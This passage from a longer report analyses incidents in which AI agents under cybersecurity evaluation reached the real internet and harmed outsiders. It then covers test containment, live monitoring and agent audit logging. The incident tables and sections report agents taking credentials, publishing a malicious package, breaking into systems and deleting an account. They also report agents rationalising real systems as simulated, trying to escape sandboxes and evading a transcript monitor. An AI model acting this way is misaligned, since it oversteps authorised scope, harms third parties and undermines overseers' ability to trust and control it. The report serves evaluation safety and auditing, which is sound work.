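After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own test records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in tests built by Irregular, a company that evaluates models for AI developers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, adds a fourth incident from January that the first search missed. In all four cases, the prompt told the agent that it was in a simulation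 without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left internet access on.

| Model | Who was affected | What the agent did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A company with nearly the same name as the fictional target | Took credentials and user records, and deleted a user's account | The agent lost access |
| Mythos 5 | 15 outside systems, probably all run by security firms that scan new software | Published a malicious software package, then entered one firm's database | The public registry removed the package within an hour, and the session later timed out |
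| Internal research model | A company unrelated to the test | Broke into its systems and downloaded files | The agent recognised a real company and stopped |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | An outside party and one person associated with it | Gained administrator access, changed settings and read personal information | The agent used up its budget of tokens |

By the time Anthropic published its July account, it had made contact with two of the three organisations affected by the first three incidents, and neither had noticed anything.

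OpenAI (2026) reported in August that one of its models had attacked a real website during a test at Irregular. As with Anthropic, the cause was a misconfigured connection. The model mistook the site for its fictional target, and it found and used credentials for operating the site. Irregular has found no effect beyond the site's own data.

### What was wrong with the tests

AISI's prompt listed the networks that the agents were allowed to attack and several systems that they weren't. But, as OpenAI points out, it didn't specify how they were allowed to use the internet. AISI hadn't been sure that models trained to behave well needed such instructions. The prompts in Anthropic's four incidents put no limit on where the agent could look for the flag.

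Those prompts did say that there was no internet access, but this was a false description, not an instruction. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks its partners to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The wording matters most when a tester's mistake leaves the agent with internet access. An agent that has read the description has some reason to conclude that any connection it finds is part of the simulation, whereas the instruction gives it a reason to stop.

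Even a clear instruction can lose its effect during a long run. In Anthropic's later experiments, a reminder of the test's scope stopped Mythos 5 immediately in 90% of cases when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted 10 to 34 hours, so a rule at the top of the prompt might not have been enough.

The network therefore has to enforce the boundary, and somebody has to check that it does. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection. A proper check would have covered every machine in the exercise, including those the agents were supposed to attack, because some of those were connected to the internet too.

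Fictional company names caused trouble in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests at Irregular. When the invented company had the same name as a real website, an agent looking for the target could find the real site instead. Testers can avoid this by using web addresses that end in ".test", which never belong to real sites.

Several agents went outside the exercise when they couldn't finish it. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude incorrectly that no permitted solution existed. The target of Anthropic's research model shut down automatically after 24 hours. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and tried to abandon the task, but the command to do that didn't work. It tried to quit seven more times during the run.

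Testers should therefore give an agent a way to end a task it can't complete. Anthropic replayed the research model's situation with an added command for ending an impossible task without penalty. In every replay, the model used the command within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. But unsolvable tasks don't fully explain why agents overstep, because some of AISI's agents did so in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

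Finally, nobody watched most of these runs live. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A live monitor could have had many hours to stop a 34-hour run.

### Choosing credentials for a test

Stray credentials made several of the incidents worse. During AISI's evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol reused a token that another developer's agent had left in public. In Anthropic's most serious case, Mythos 5 reached the internet with credentials it found inside the exercise. A tester therefore has to check every credential the agent might come across, as well as those it is supposed to have.

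By default, Anthropic's rules for partners allow a test environment only one outside connection, to the service that runs the model. The keys for that service must stay outside the environment, because an agent that found a key might be able to call the model directly, without the harness limiting or recording what it did.

For the expenses agent, the safest credentials are tokens that name the dummy payment service as their destination and expire when the test ends. Before the first run, the tester should send one to the real payment service and confirm that the service rejects it. The tester should also search the copied mailbox and drive for real passwords and keys, because the copies may contain working credentials for systems that nobody meant to include in the test.

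Sometimes the company will need to use the real payment service, for instance to see how the agent handles a refused payment. It could create a separate key that allows payments of up to $1 each, with the company's own second account as the only registered supplier. With a limit of 20 payments, the agent could move at most $20 a day instead of $40,000, and the company would still have the money. But the service would now refuse a normal $640 invoice, and invoices for 64 cents would look odd, so the safer test is also less realistic.

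### Were the models or the tests to blame?

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It reasoned that the prompts had led the models to mistake real systems for simulated ones, which was arguably reasonable. It was also encouraged that its most recent model, the internal research model, had stopped after recognising a real company.

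By September, Anthropic still regarded the open connection as the immediate cause, but it now also faulted the models for biased reasoning (interpreting evidence selectively to justify carrying on) and recklessness (being willing to risk harm to finish the task). Mythos 5, for example, noted early on that publishing its package on the real internet would be wrong, then reasoned its way back to the conclusion that the internet was simulated. Anthropic said it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they had written.

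The research model's restraint was also weaker evidence than it had seemed. Anthropic restarted the model many times from the point where it had stopped, and the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of those runs.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* puts more of the blame on the tests. It argues that because the same partner built all four tests, the problem lies in the supply chain for evaluations, not in four independent model failures. This explains the open connection well, but not AISI's incident, because AISI ran the tests in its own environment and knew that the internet was on.

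The choice of model also seems to have mattered, judging by AISI's numbers. Agents overstepped in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of the 44 with the other five models. The exact rates mean little, because the faulty prompts may not have been spread evenly across the models and the runs influenced one another. Still, the test set-up probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

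In October, UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) likewise treated the models' failure to respect limits as a contributing cause. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in simulated versions of the original test, Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The paper reports similar but less prominent results for models from other developers.

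Anthropic now says it made a mistake in training Mythos 5 that probably contributed to the model's behaviour. It had prepared tasks that were impossible because of a legitimate obstacle, and that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It left these tasks out of the final version's training, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy.

Both explanations seem right, because either a sealed network or a more cautious model would have prevented most of the harm. An evaluator should fix the network first, since it is much easier to check that a machine has no connection than that a model will never misuse one.

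### Would newer models do the same?

Anthropic built simulated scenarios to compare models. One was a hacking exercise whose only solution was outside the permitted systems. A run counted as severely harmful if the agent faked an identity, planted something malicious, deceived a person or broke into an outsider's system. Another scenario gave the agent ordinary programming and data work that it couldn't complete without testing or crossing the boundary of its isolated environment.

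| Model | Hacking exercise: runs with a severely harmful action | Ordinary technical work: runs with an attempt to get out |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's newest models in the comparison, did much better than Mythos 5, as Anthropic emphasises. But in the hacking exercise they did no better than Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.7, so the results look more like one unusually bad model than steady improvement. The second scenario gives clearer evidence of progress. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst model there too, although its own figures show Sonnet 4.6 doing worse.

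The second scenario is also more relevant to most companies. The expenses agent will sometimes have a task it can't complete with the access it has, but it will never take part in a hacking exercise.

The rates probably overstate how often these models would cause harm in practice. An automated auditor ran the scenarios and tried to bring out bad behaviour, which a fixed test wouldn't do. Anthropic also doesn't know how often agents in ordinary use meet an impossible task or unclear authorisation.

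### Why a simulation may not predict real behaviour

In every run of the hacking exercise where a model took a severely harmful action, it had written that something about the situation was fake. Mythos 5 described the whole environment as fake in 76% of these runs, and in the other 24% it described the systems as real but the people as bots or actors. The models were right that something was fake, since Anthropic had simulated everything. Some of the simulated people's messages may have revealed this because a language model wrote them.

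The effect on a test result can be large. Let s be the chance that an agent takes its surroundings for a simulation, a the chance that it causes harm if it does, and b the chance that it causes harm if it takes them to be real. Then:

```
chance of harm = s × a + (1 − s) × b
```

Suppose an agent causes harm 40% of the time when it believes it is in a simulation, and never when it believes the systems are real. If it recognizes a simulated test 80% of the time, it will cause simulated harm in 32% of runs. If it mistakes real systems for a simulation 1% of the time, it will cause real harm in 0.4% of runs. The simulated rate is 80 times the real one, even though the agent's tendencies are the same in both settings.

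This is reassuring only if the agent rarely makes that mistake, and in Anthropic's incidents two of the four models made it for much of a run. Anthropic suspects that training contributes, because many of its training environments are simulations and a model that is unsure may be inclined to conclude that it is in one. If a misleading prompt raised s to 50%, the agent in the example would cause real harm in 20% of runs.

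Testers also cannot safely assume that b is zero. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company and carried on because it assumed the company was part of the exercise. To measure a and b, a tester has to rely on what the model writes about its surroundings, but what it writes may not be what determines its actions.

A simulation can also make an agent look safer than it is, if the model behaves better when it recognises a test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the tests. In the second case, the improvement might not carry over to real work.

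Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems sensible, because a model that treats attacks as acceptable in a simulation is dangerous whenever it mistakes a real system for one. But the rate of bad behaviour in a test shouldn't be read as a forecast of the rate in real use.

The expenses agent's tester can reduce the problem by using copies of old invoices with real amounts and ordinary supplier names. The tester should also search the transcripts for remarks by the agent that the setting looks fake, and report those runs separately. The company should be worried if the agent behaved well only in those runs.

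### What evaluators and developers changed

AISI used to give its hacking tests internet access as standard. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that this practice has ended, and AISI now requires a reason for giving a test access. AISI is also building finer network controls and live monitoring that can block an action, and adding checks that each task has a permitted solution.

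Anthropic paused hacking tests of its unreleased models by outside testers and briefly paused its own. Both have resumed. Anthropic built a monitor that checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When the monitor detects either, it blocks the tool call before the harness carries it out, ends the task and alerts a person.

Anthropic has also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow a set of rules. By default, tests should run in an isolated environment with no internet access, and the organisation should verify the isolation before every evaluation. It should also have the model look for ways out of the environment beforehand, under close supervision and with instructions to stop and report if it finds one. The organisation should confirm that the task is solvable, state the permitted targets and actions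 in the prompt, and monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run.

A monitor can miss more when it sees the model's reasoning. Anthropic ran an existing monitor, which reviews transcripts after a run, on the record of the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. The new live monitors catch the incidents reliably, but Anthropic built them after learning what had happened, so this result doesn't show how well they would catch a new kind of failure.

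In August, OpenAI announced a review of its outside testing that would cover isolation, credentials, monitoring, when to stop a run, and who must be told about an incident. Irregular paused the affected evaluations, added safeguards and began work on a paper about containing such tests.

These changes make tests safer but somewhat less realistic. An agent without internet access can't download the tools a criminal would use, so a sealed test may underestimate what it can do. Anthropic still allows tests with internet access, but it will first work with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop an agent that leaves the permitted scope.

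### The European Commission's planned investigations

The European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's incidents. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that they could open in December 2026 or slip to January. Officially, the Commission has only requested information and is assessing the companies' replies. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales for breaking the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI.

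The Commission sent its requests in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews, the Commission had decided that the documents the companies provided voluntarily were insufficient. It asked about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. It also asked whether the incidents had affected any EU-based organisations.

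The AI Act may not apply to the incidents, because it exempts research and they happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. If the exemption covers such tests, the Act would give the Commission little power over a test that harms outsiders, even though evaluators often switch off the usual safeguards for these tests.

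## What must be recorded, and can an agent's run be reproduced?

OpenAI found the Medicare incident by reviewing billions of past agent runs, and Anthropic found its fourth incident in test records that an earlier search had missed. Neither company could have done this without stored transcripts. The owner of an expenses agent will also need them, on a smaller scale, perhaps when a supplier complains that its money never arrived.

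*NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agents, lists four questions that follow every incident: what exactly the agent did, whether anyone can trust the record, whether someone can inspect or reproduce the run later, and what changed and what that affected. Conventional tools leave most of these unanswered.

### What an auditor needs from one run

An ordinary payment log holds the time, the amount and the recipient. For an agent, the auditor also needs to know what the model had read, what it could have done instead and whose authority it used. A record of the $640 payment to the cleaning firm might look like this:

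```
run and step:     run 417, step 4, 1 December 2026, 09:14:07
software:         harness 3.2; model version reported by provider
instructions:     version 12, full text stored separately
tools, in order:  read_mail, search_drive, submit_payment
inputs:           email 881 (outside sender); order 318 (company file)
tool call:        submit_payment: cleaning firm, account ending 4471,
                  $640, order 318
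result:           accepted, reference P-5520
credential:       token 77, scope submit-payment
acting for:       maria
approval:         none required (under $1,000 and matches order)
outside check:    payment service lists P-5520, $640, account ending 4471
```

| Missing field | What the auditor can no longer establish |
|---|---|
| Software versions | Whether earlier test results apply to this run |
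| Instructions | Whether the agent broke a rule or nobody gave it one |
| Tools and their order | What else the model could have done, and whether the order affected its choice |
| Inputs and their sources | Whether the account number came from a company file or a stranger's email |
| Tool call and result | What the agent requested, and whether the service accepted or refused it |
| Credential | Which permissions the request carried, and which token to revoke |
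| Person it acted for | Who delegated the authority and can say whether the payment was part of the job |
| Approval | Whether a payment above $1,000 complied with the company's rule |
| Outside check | Whether the money went where the agent reported |

The harness should record the model settings it actually sent as well as those the company requested, as *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) recommends. The two can differ. Gray Swan found that models had reasoned in runs it had labelled "without thinking".

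Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that ran an automatic monitor on existing agent logs. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, so when a rule depended on earlier events, the monitor could only flag risky types of action. It caught most attacks but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs.

Recording that Maria approved a payment may not be enough. If an agent retries a step or resumes after a crash, it may receive a new single-use token each time, so one approval could lead to several payments. Shah and Kathrotia therefore want the record to include the approval's number and how many times the harness has used that approval.

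Mandl and colleagues would also record the state of the company's data before the run and the result of the check that allowed the outcome to take effect. They argue that an audit doesn't require an exact repeat of the run, provided the record shows how the outcome arose and why the company accepted it. This standard is sensible because an exact repeat is often impossible.

### Replay, re-execution and resampling

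Replay means stepping through a recorded run using the stored model outputs and tool results, so no money moves. If an auditor replays the $640 payment, the harness takes the model's reply from storage and should produce the same payment request. A mismatch points to a gap in the record or a change in the harness. Replay can't show whether the model would make the same choice again, because the model doesn't run.

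Re-execution means running the agent again from the same starting conditions, with the model generating new replies. If the agent pays the wrong account again, the auditor knows that the failure can recur. If it doesn't, the auditor learns very little, because one clean run is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%. *Pollard* (2026) describes rerunning an agent on a model hosted on a provider's servers as a new random experiment rather than an exact replay.

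Resampling means restarting the model many times from one point in a transcript to see how often it acts the same way. Suppose an auditor restarts the expenses agent 100 times from the moment it read an invoice, and it pays the wrong account 30 times. The chance of that payment from that point is then about 30%, give or take nine percentage points. This estimate applies to the current model, which may differ from the one that made the original payment. Investigators can also look for causes by changing part of the transcript before restarting the model.

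An auditor can also repeat only the permission decisions. *Faramesh* (2026) describes re-evaluating past requests under a new policy without running the agent or carrying out its actions. For example, after the agent edited a purchase order to get an invoice through, the company might write a rule against paying any order the agent has changed. It could then apply the rule to six months of records and count the payments the rule would have stopped. The count wouldn't show what the agent would have tried after each refusal.

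### Deterministic replay, step by step

Mudasiru (2026), in *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems*, presents a tool called agrepl that records an agent's network traffic and plays it back:

1. During the original run, a program called a proxy sits between the agent and the network. All requests to outside services, and their replies, pass through it.
2. The proxy saves the requests and replies as a structured record.
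3. For the replay, agrepl cuts off all outgoing network access and starts the agent's program again.
4. When the program sends a request, agrepl calculates a key from it, looks for the recorded request with the same key and returns the stored reply.
5. A comparison then separates meaningful differences between the runs from noise in the technical headers that accompany web requests.

Mudasiru reports 250 replays across five workloads, all faithful to the original. The median time per step fell by 98.3%. The perfect score mainly confirms that the tool works as designed, since all the replies came from storage. Replay is still useful to a programmer, who can reproduce a fault in the harness as often as necessary without paying for the model or risking that the agent repeats a payment.

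*Repair or Resample?* (2026) is about groups of agents, but its four conditions for guaranteed replay also make sense for a single agent. The task, code and settings must stay the same. The harness must always respond the same way to the same inputs. The record must include every model reply, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affected the run. The replay program must check that each request matches the recorded one before it returns the stored reply.

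Programmers can easily break these conditions by accident. If the harness puts the current date in the prompt, a replay tomorrow will produce a different request. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a strict replay mode that fails and identifies the event responsible when part of the program has read the clock. A permissive mode would allow the clock read. A network proxy can't capture files the agent reads from its own disk, so the harness would have to save those separately.

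#### When outside systems have changed

Replay still works after outside systems have changed, but it doesn't show those changes. The stored reply will show that the payment service accepted $640 even if the cleaning firm has since closed its account. *Proof of Execution* (2026) accordingly claims only internal consistency with the recorded context. It distinguishes calculations that a program can repeat, saved copies of data, and changing inputs that nobody captured, which replay can't cover.

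Stored replies are also of limited use for testing a fix. If the company tells the agent to check every supplier's address before paying, the model will request an address, and the old recording will have no reply. *Replayable Financial Agents* says the tester needs a rule for such unmatched calls. The tester could stop the run there or connect the agent to a simulated supplier register, but an invented reply would make the rest of the run a new test rather than a replay.

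Changes in outside systems directly affect the result of re-execution, so the tester needs copies of the mailbox, drive and payment records from before the original run. Companies rarely keep such copies for every run, but they could reasonably do so for tests and for runs that can move a lot of money.

### Execution lineage

Execution lineage records which results depend on which others, so a system can reuse some of its work and redo the rest. *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs* (Rosen and Rosen, 2026) divides a job into steps with declared inputs and saved outputs. In the expenses agent, step A could extract the supplier and amount from the invoice, step B find the purchase order, and step C compare the two and recommend whether to pay.

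Every step gets an identity in the form of a hash, which is a short code calculated from data. Changing the data changes the code. In simplified form:

```
identity = hash(definition of the step,
                its inputs,
                identities of the steps it depends on)
```

The system reuses a step's saved output exactly if the step's identity hasn't changed. Otherwise, it reruns that step and every step that depends on it. If someone corrected a purchase order from $650 to $690, the system would rerun steps B and C but keep the result of step A. An auditor could use these dependencies to find every recommendation that relied on the wrong price.

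Rosen and Rosen tested this on a policy memo about expanding telehealth, running each of two tasks three times. They compared the lineage system with two versions of an ordinary agent loop, one of which was also told about the latest change. In one task, the change concerned staff recruitment, which was unrelated to the memo, and the lineage system correctly left the memo alone all three times. Both ordinary loops rewrote it every time. The loop that wasn't told about the change added recruitment material in two of three runs, and the loop that was told added it in all three. Knowing what had changed evidently didn't help the loop decide whether the change was relevant.

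In the other task, someone added a budget rule to an intermediate document. All the systems put the rule in the final memo, but only the lineage system kept the memo fully consistent with the intermediate documents, scoring 1.0 while both loops scored 0.5. The lineage system was slower, taking 73.6 seconds compared with 38.7 and 31.1 for the loops.

These are small tests by two employees of the company ThruWire, on one subject and with one family of models. The lineage system also had an advantage because only it received the map of dependencies. Rosen and Rosen acknowledge this and say they aimed to compare whole systems.

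The harder problem for an agent with credentials is that some steps change the outside world. Rosen and Rosen promise reproducible results only when the inputs, the model and the tool outputs are fixed. If an employee corrects a purchase order and the system doesn't reload the file, the step's identity stays the same and the system reuses an outdated result. Running a payment step again could pay the supplier twice. The company should use lineage for the work that leads up to a payment and a separate control to ensure the payment happens only once.

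### Would the same model produce the same output again?

There is good evidence that a model's output can be nearly repeatable. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) cites a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which more than 98% of tokens were identical when they regenerated a model's output with fixed sampling settings. A system called EigenAI reportedly achieved perfect agreement on fixed hardware.

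Zhou's own results vary much more. His study of nine models from seven providers used 15,120 comparisons to measure how closely repeated outputs matched, character by character. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.987 out of 1, but DeepSeek's model scored 0.225 and Kimi K2.5 scored 0.169. Agents writing code were far more consistent than agents writing prose.

Zhou wants to use such comparisons to detect when a provider has secretly substituted another model. This looks feasible for Haiku but doubtful for Kimi, whose score was barely above 0.114, the average match between outputs from different providers. Zhou mistakenly describes 0.114 as well below the pass mark for prose, which is 0.10. An average pair of outputs from different providers would therefore pass on that measure alone. Zhou also proposes combining four measures of similarity, which may work better.

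Hosted models can give different outputs for the same request even at a temperature of zero, and some leading models no longer accept a temperature setting. Providers can also change hosted models without notice. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reports that a local model replays exactly when it handles one request at a time with a fixed seed.

These findings are compatible because a laboratory that controls the hardware, software and settings can get nearly identical output, but a company that buys access to a hosted model usually can't. Even if 98% of tokens match, one that differs could change the expenses agent's decision from "pay" to "refer". The company should save the model's output during the run, since it may never be able to generate it again.

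### Tamper-evident logs

An auditor also has to know that nobody has changed the record. In a hash chain, each record includes the hash of the one before it:

```
hash of record n = hash(contents of record n, hash of record n − 1)
```

Suppose someone later changes the $640 in record 4 to $600. Record 4's hash will no longer match the one stored in record 5. Deleting or reordering records in the middle of the chain causes a similar mismatch.

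But someone who controls the whole log could change record 4 and recalculate every later hash. They could also delete the last ten records and leave a shorter chain that looks valid. The company can guard against both by regularly giving the latest hash to someone outside its control, such as its external accountant. According to Shah and Kathrotia, the Agent Flight Recorder system can publish such hashes on a public ledger. In tests on synthetic data, it detected edits, deletions, reordering and attempts to create a second version of the log. It added about 48 microseconds per event.

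Shah and Kathrotia assume that the harness writes the log to a store the agent can't change. Their design doesn't cover a compromised harness or an operator who can rewrite the store, though an outside auditor may have most reason to doubt the operator. In Zhou's design, the sender signs each message so that the receiver can't alter it unnoticed. If the payment service signed what it received from the agent, the company couldn't change its own copy without detection.

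A hash chain can't show that a record was true or complete when it was written. If the agent finds a way to act that the harness doesn't log, the chain will still be valid even though the action is missing. Shah and Kathrotia regard such unlogged routes as an unsolved problem, along with attacks that flood the log with events. An auditor should therefore compare the agent's log with the payment service's own records, which the harness didn't write.

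### Long runs, memory and files

The five-step payment fits into one prompt, but an agent that works for weeks has to keep information elsewhere. Its harness may replace old messages with a summary (compaction), save notes in a memory for later runs, and read and write files. An error can enter at any of these points and cause harm much later. A log of tool calls would show the harmful payment but not where the error began.

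Suppose Maria tells the agent in the first week never to pay the builder before a site inspection. In the second week, the harness summarises the conversation and leaves out that instruction. In the third week, the agent pays the builder before an inspection, and every tool call looks normal. Such losses seem to be common. In one set of tests that Shah and Kathrotia cite, summaries kept only 17% of users' constraints on average.

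Memory can also make a claim look more authoritative than it was. A supplier may write that the finance team has accepted a new price, and the agent's memory may keep the claim but lose the fact that it came from the supplier. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that found this failure in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Labelling each stored memory with its source's level of authority eliminated the unauthorised actions it caused.

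Undoing a mistake can also leave traces, because a server that runs a model may keep intermediate calculations from text it has already processed. In another study, these calculations changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the harness had removed the abandoned steps from the prompt. Clearing the stored calculations fixed every case. A company using a hosted model usually can't inspect them, so Shah and Kathrotia suggest that the harness at least record that this part of the state was hidden.

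One general solution is to write a record whenever information moves between the prompt, the history of the run, the long-term memory and the outside world. The record includes where the information came from, how far the agent should trust it and what changed on the way. When the agent writes a summary, the record lists the user's constraints before and after summarization. When it saves a memory, the record links that memory to the email or file it came from. An auditor can then trace a payment back through the memory to the original email.

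Shah and Kathrotia tested the method on 240 simulated runs, half harmless and half with a planted fault. They compared it with a log of tool calls and with OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard for recording what software does.

| Records kept | Faulty runs detected | Harmless runs wrongly flagged | Faulty runs traced to the right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry events | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
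| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, fixed checks only | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Transfer records, with added model checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

Shah and Kathrotia chose six types of fault that their records were designed to reveal, so their 98.3% rate of correct tracing is not an estimate of how often the method would explain a real incident. When they removed the links between pieces of information from their records, the rate fell to 48.3%. The low scores for tool-call logs are more informative than the 98.3%, because many companies may have few other records.

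Storage and computing time are weak reasons for not keeping these records. The records averaged 524 bytes each, or about half a megabyte per thousand transfers, and the fixed checks typically took less than a tenth of a millisecond. Full texts and screenshots take much more space, but the more serious problem with them is privacy.

### Full records contain private data and secrets

A full transcript of the expenses agent's work contains suppliers' bank details, employees' emails and perhaps part of the payroll file. Anyone who can read the transcript can read all of this, even without access to the original systems. If the harness stores whole network requests, it also stores the tokens attached to them. The log should identify each token by number instead of including the token itself.

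Companies can replace some data with hashes, but an ordinary hash of a predictable value offers little protection. A payment of up to $2,000 has only 200,000 possible values in whole cents, so a laptop could hash them all in about a second and find the match. For fixed identifiers, Shah and Kathrotia recommend keyed hashes, which nobody can test guesses against without a secret key. The full text that reviewers need would go into a separate store, encrypted or with restricted access.

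*Pollard* takes a similar approach to publishing research, releasing hashes of its files while keeping the licensed prompts and the providers' transcripts private. Outsiders can then detect a changed file, but they need the originals to judge what the agent did.

This is a trade-off, because nobody can replay a run from hashes. The auditor of the expenses agent needs the email itself to see why the model paid. If the company keeps the text outside the hash chain, it can delete the text later and the chain stays valid, since it contains only the hash. But the auditor could then no longer replay that run. A reasonable policy might be to keep full text for a few months, and longer for payments that someone has questioned. The agent's memory complicates this because, according to Shah and Kathrotia, the company must keep the source of a memory for as long as the agent uses that memory.

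### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets logging rules for "high-risk" systems. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. Articles 19 and 26 require the system's provider and the organisation using it to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws, particularly on data protection, provide otherwise.

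These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cobalt. The Data Protection Report (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone systems listed in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act, which include the logging articles.

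The expenses agent probably isn't a high-risk system, because Annex III doesn't list paying invoices. An agent that screens job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness normally would be. Even for high-risk systems, the Act mostly states what the logs are for. It lists the fields they must contain only for systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces. A company could therefore keep logs for the required six months and still be unable to say which email led to a payment.

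### How many organisations can audit their agents?

In a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 84% said they had visibility into how AI accesses their data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes (Zorz, *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, October 2026). Illumio, a security company, published the survey, which covered ten markets (Lagonsin, *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*, 2026). About a quarter of respondents said AI had produced or triggered an unauthorised action in the past year.

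Illumio sells products for limiting what systems can reach, so it has an interest in showing that companies lack control, but another survey had a similar result. SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control* reports that 46% of respondents couldn't easily produce a complete record of one agent's actions over the previous 30 days. Only 32.2% said they could automatically detect and contain, within minutes, an action outside an agent's remit.

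Both surveys rely on what people say about their own organisations, and the 49% may well be too high. Someone whose system logs every tool call could honestly answer yes, but Shah and Kathrotia's tests suggest that such a log often isn't enough to explain a failure. A company can check its own answer by picking one of last month's payments at random and asking staff to fill in every line of the sample record for it.

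## How do investigators establish what an agent did, and why?

If a supplier complains that its money never arrived, the expenses agent's owner knows which payment to look for. Anthropic had no such starting point in July 2026, when it searched old test records to see whether any of its agents had reached the internet unnoticed. It had to find the incidents before it could explain them, and its first attempts to do both fell short. The September review corrected those attempts and describes its methods in unusual detail.

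### Searching millions of transcripts

Anthropic first searched 141,006 runs in which it believed an agent could have reached the internet during a hacking test. It reported finding three incidents, in six runs. Because the company had many transcripts and wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, it used an AI agent to do the searching, a method called "agentic search". The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also turned out to have an open internet connection. Staff found these transcripts, which included the fourth incident, in August while assembling records for METR.

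The choice of runs was probably also a weakness. The tests had gone wrong because nobody knew about the connection, so any list of runs that might have had a connection was likely to be incomplete.

For the second search, Anthropic cast a much wider net. It took in roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests that had nothing to do with hacking. The search had two stages:

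1. A scan of every transcript looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses. It picked out 9.2 million transcripts, or about 1.9%.
2. Claude, Anthropic's own model, reviewed those 9.2 million.

The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. That wording leaves room for lesser ones.

Either stage could have missed something. The scan would miss a run if the agent reached an outside system but the transcript contained no recognisable address. The reviewing model could misclassify a transcript, and making it flag transcripts more readily would produce more false alarms. If it wrongly flagged one transcript in a thousand, people would have 9,200 false alarms to check.

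Finding the four known incidents again is a weak test of the search. A search that caught 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like. Checking a random sample of the discarded transcripts wouldn't rule out many missed incidents either. If 3,000 sampled transcripts were all clean, the 3/n rule would still allow incidents in up to 0.1% of the discarded transcripts, or about 470,000.

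A better check is to plant invented incidents among the records and count how many the search finds. The expenses agent's owner could hide 20 made-up wrong payments, of several kinds, in a copy of last year's transcripts. If the search found only 12, the owner would know not to put much trust in a clean result.

The Next Web doubts that many other developers could run a search on Anthropic's scale. It also points out that legal duties to report an incident begin only once the company knows about it. A company that searches less thoroughly may therefore have less to report.

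### What the models wrote

To explain the incidents, Anthropic mainly read each model's actions and the reasoning it wrote before each one. Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package, wrote "smells like the REAL internet" about a website's defences against bots. One action later, it again described the internet as simulated.

To find out how much evidence the model had explained away, Anthropic showed each tool result from the run, on its own, to fresh copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. In its reasoning during the incident, the model had clearly treated only about 1% as signs of the real internet. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and had not addressed whether the other 27% were real.

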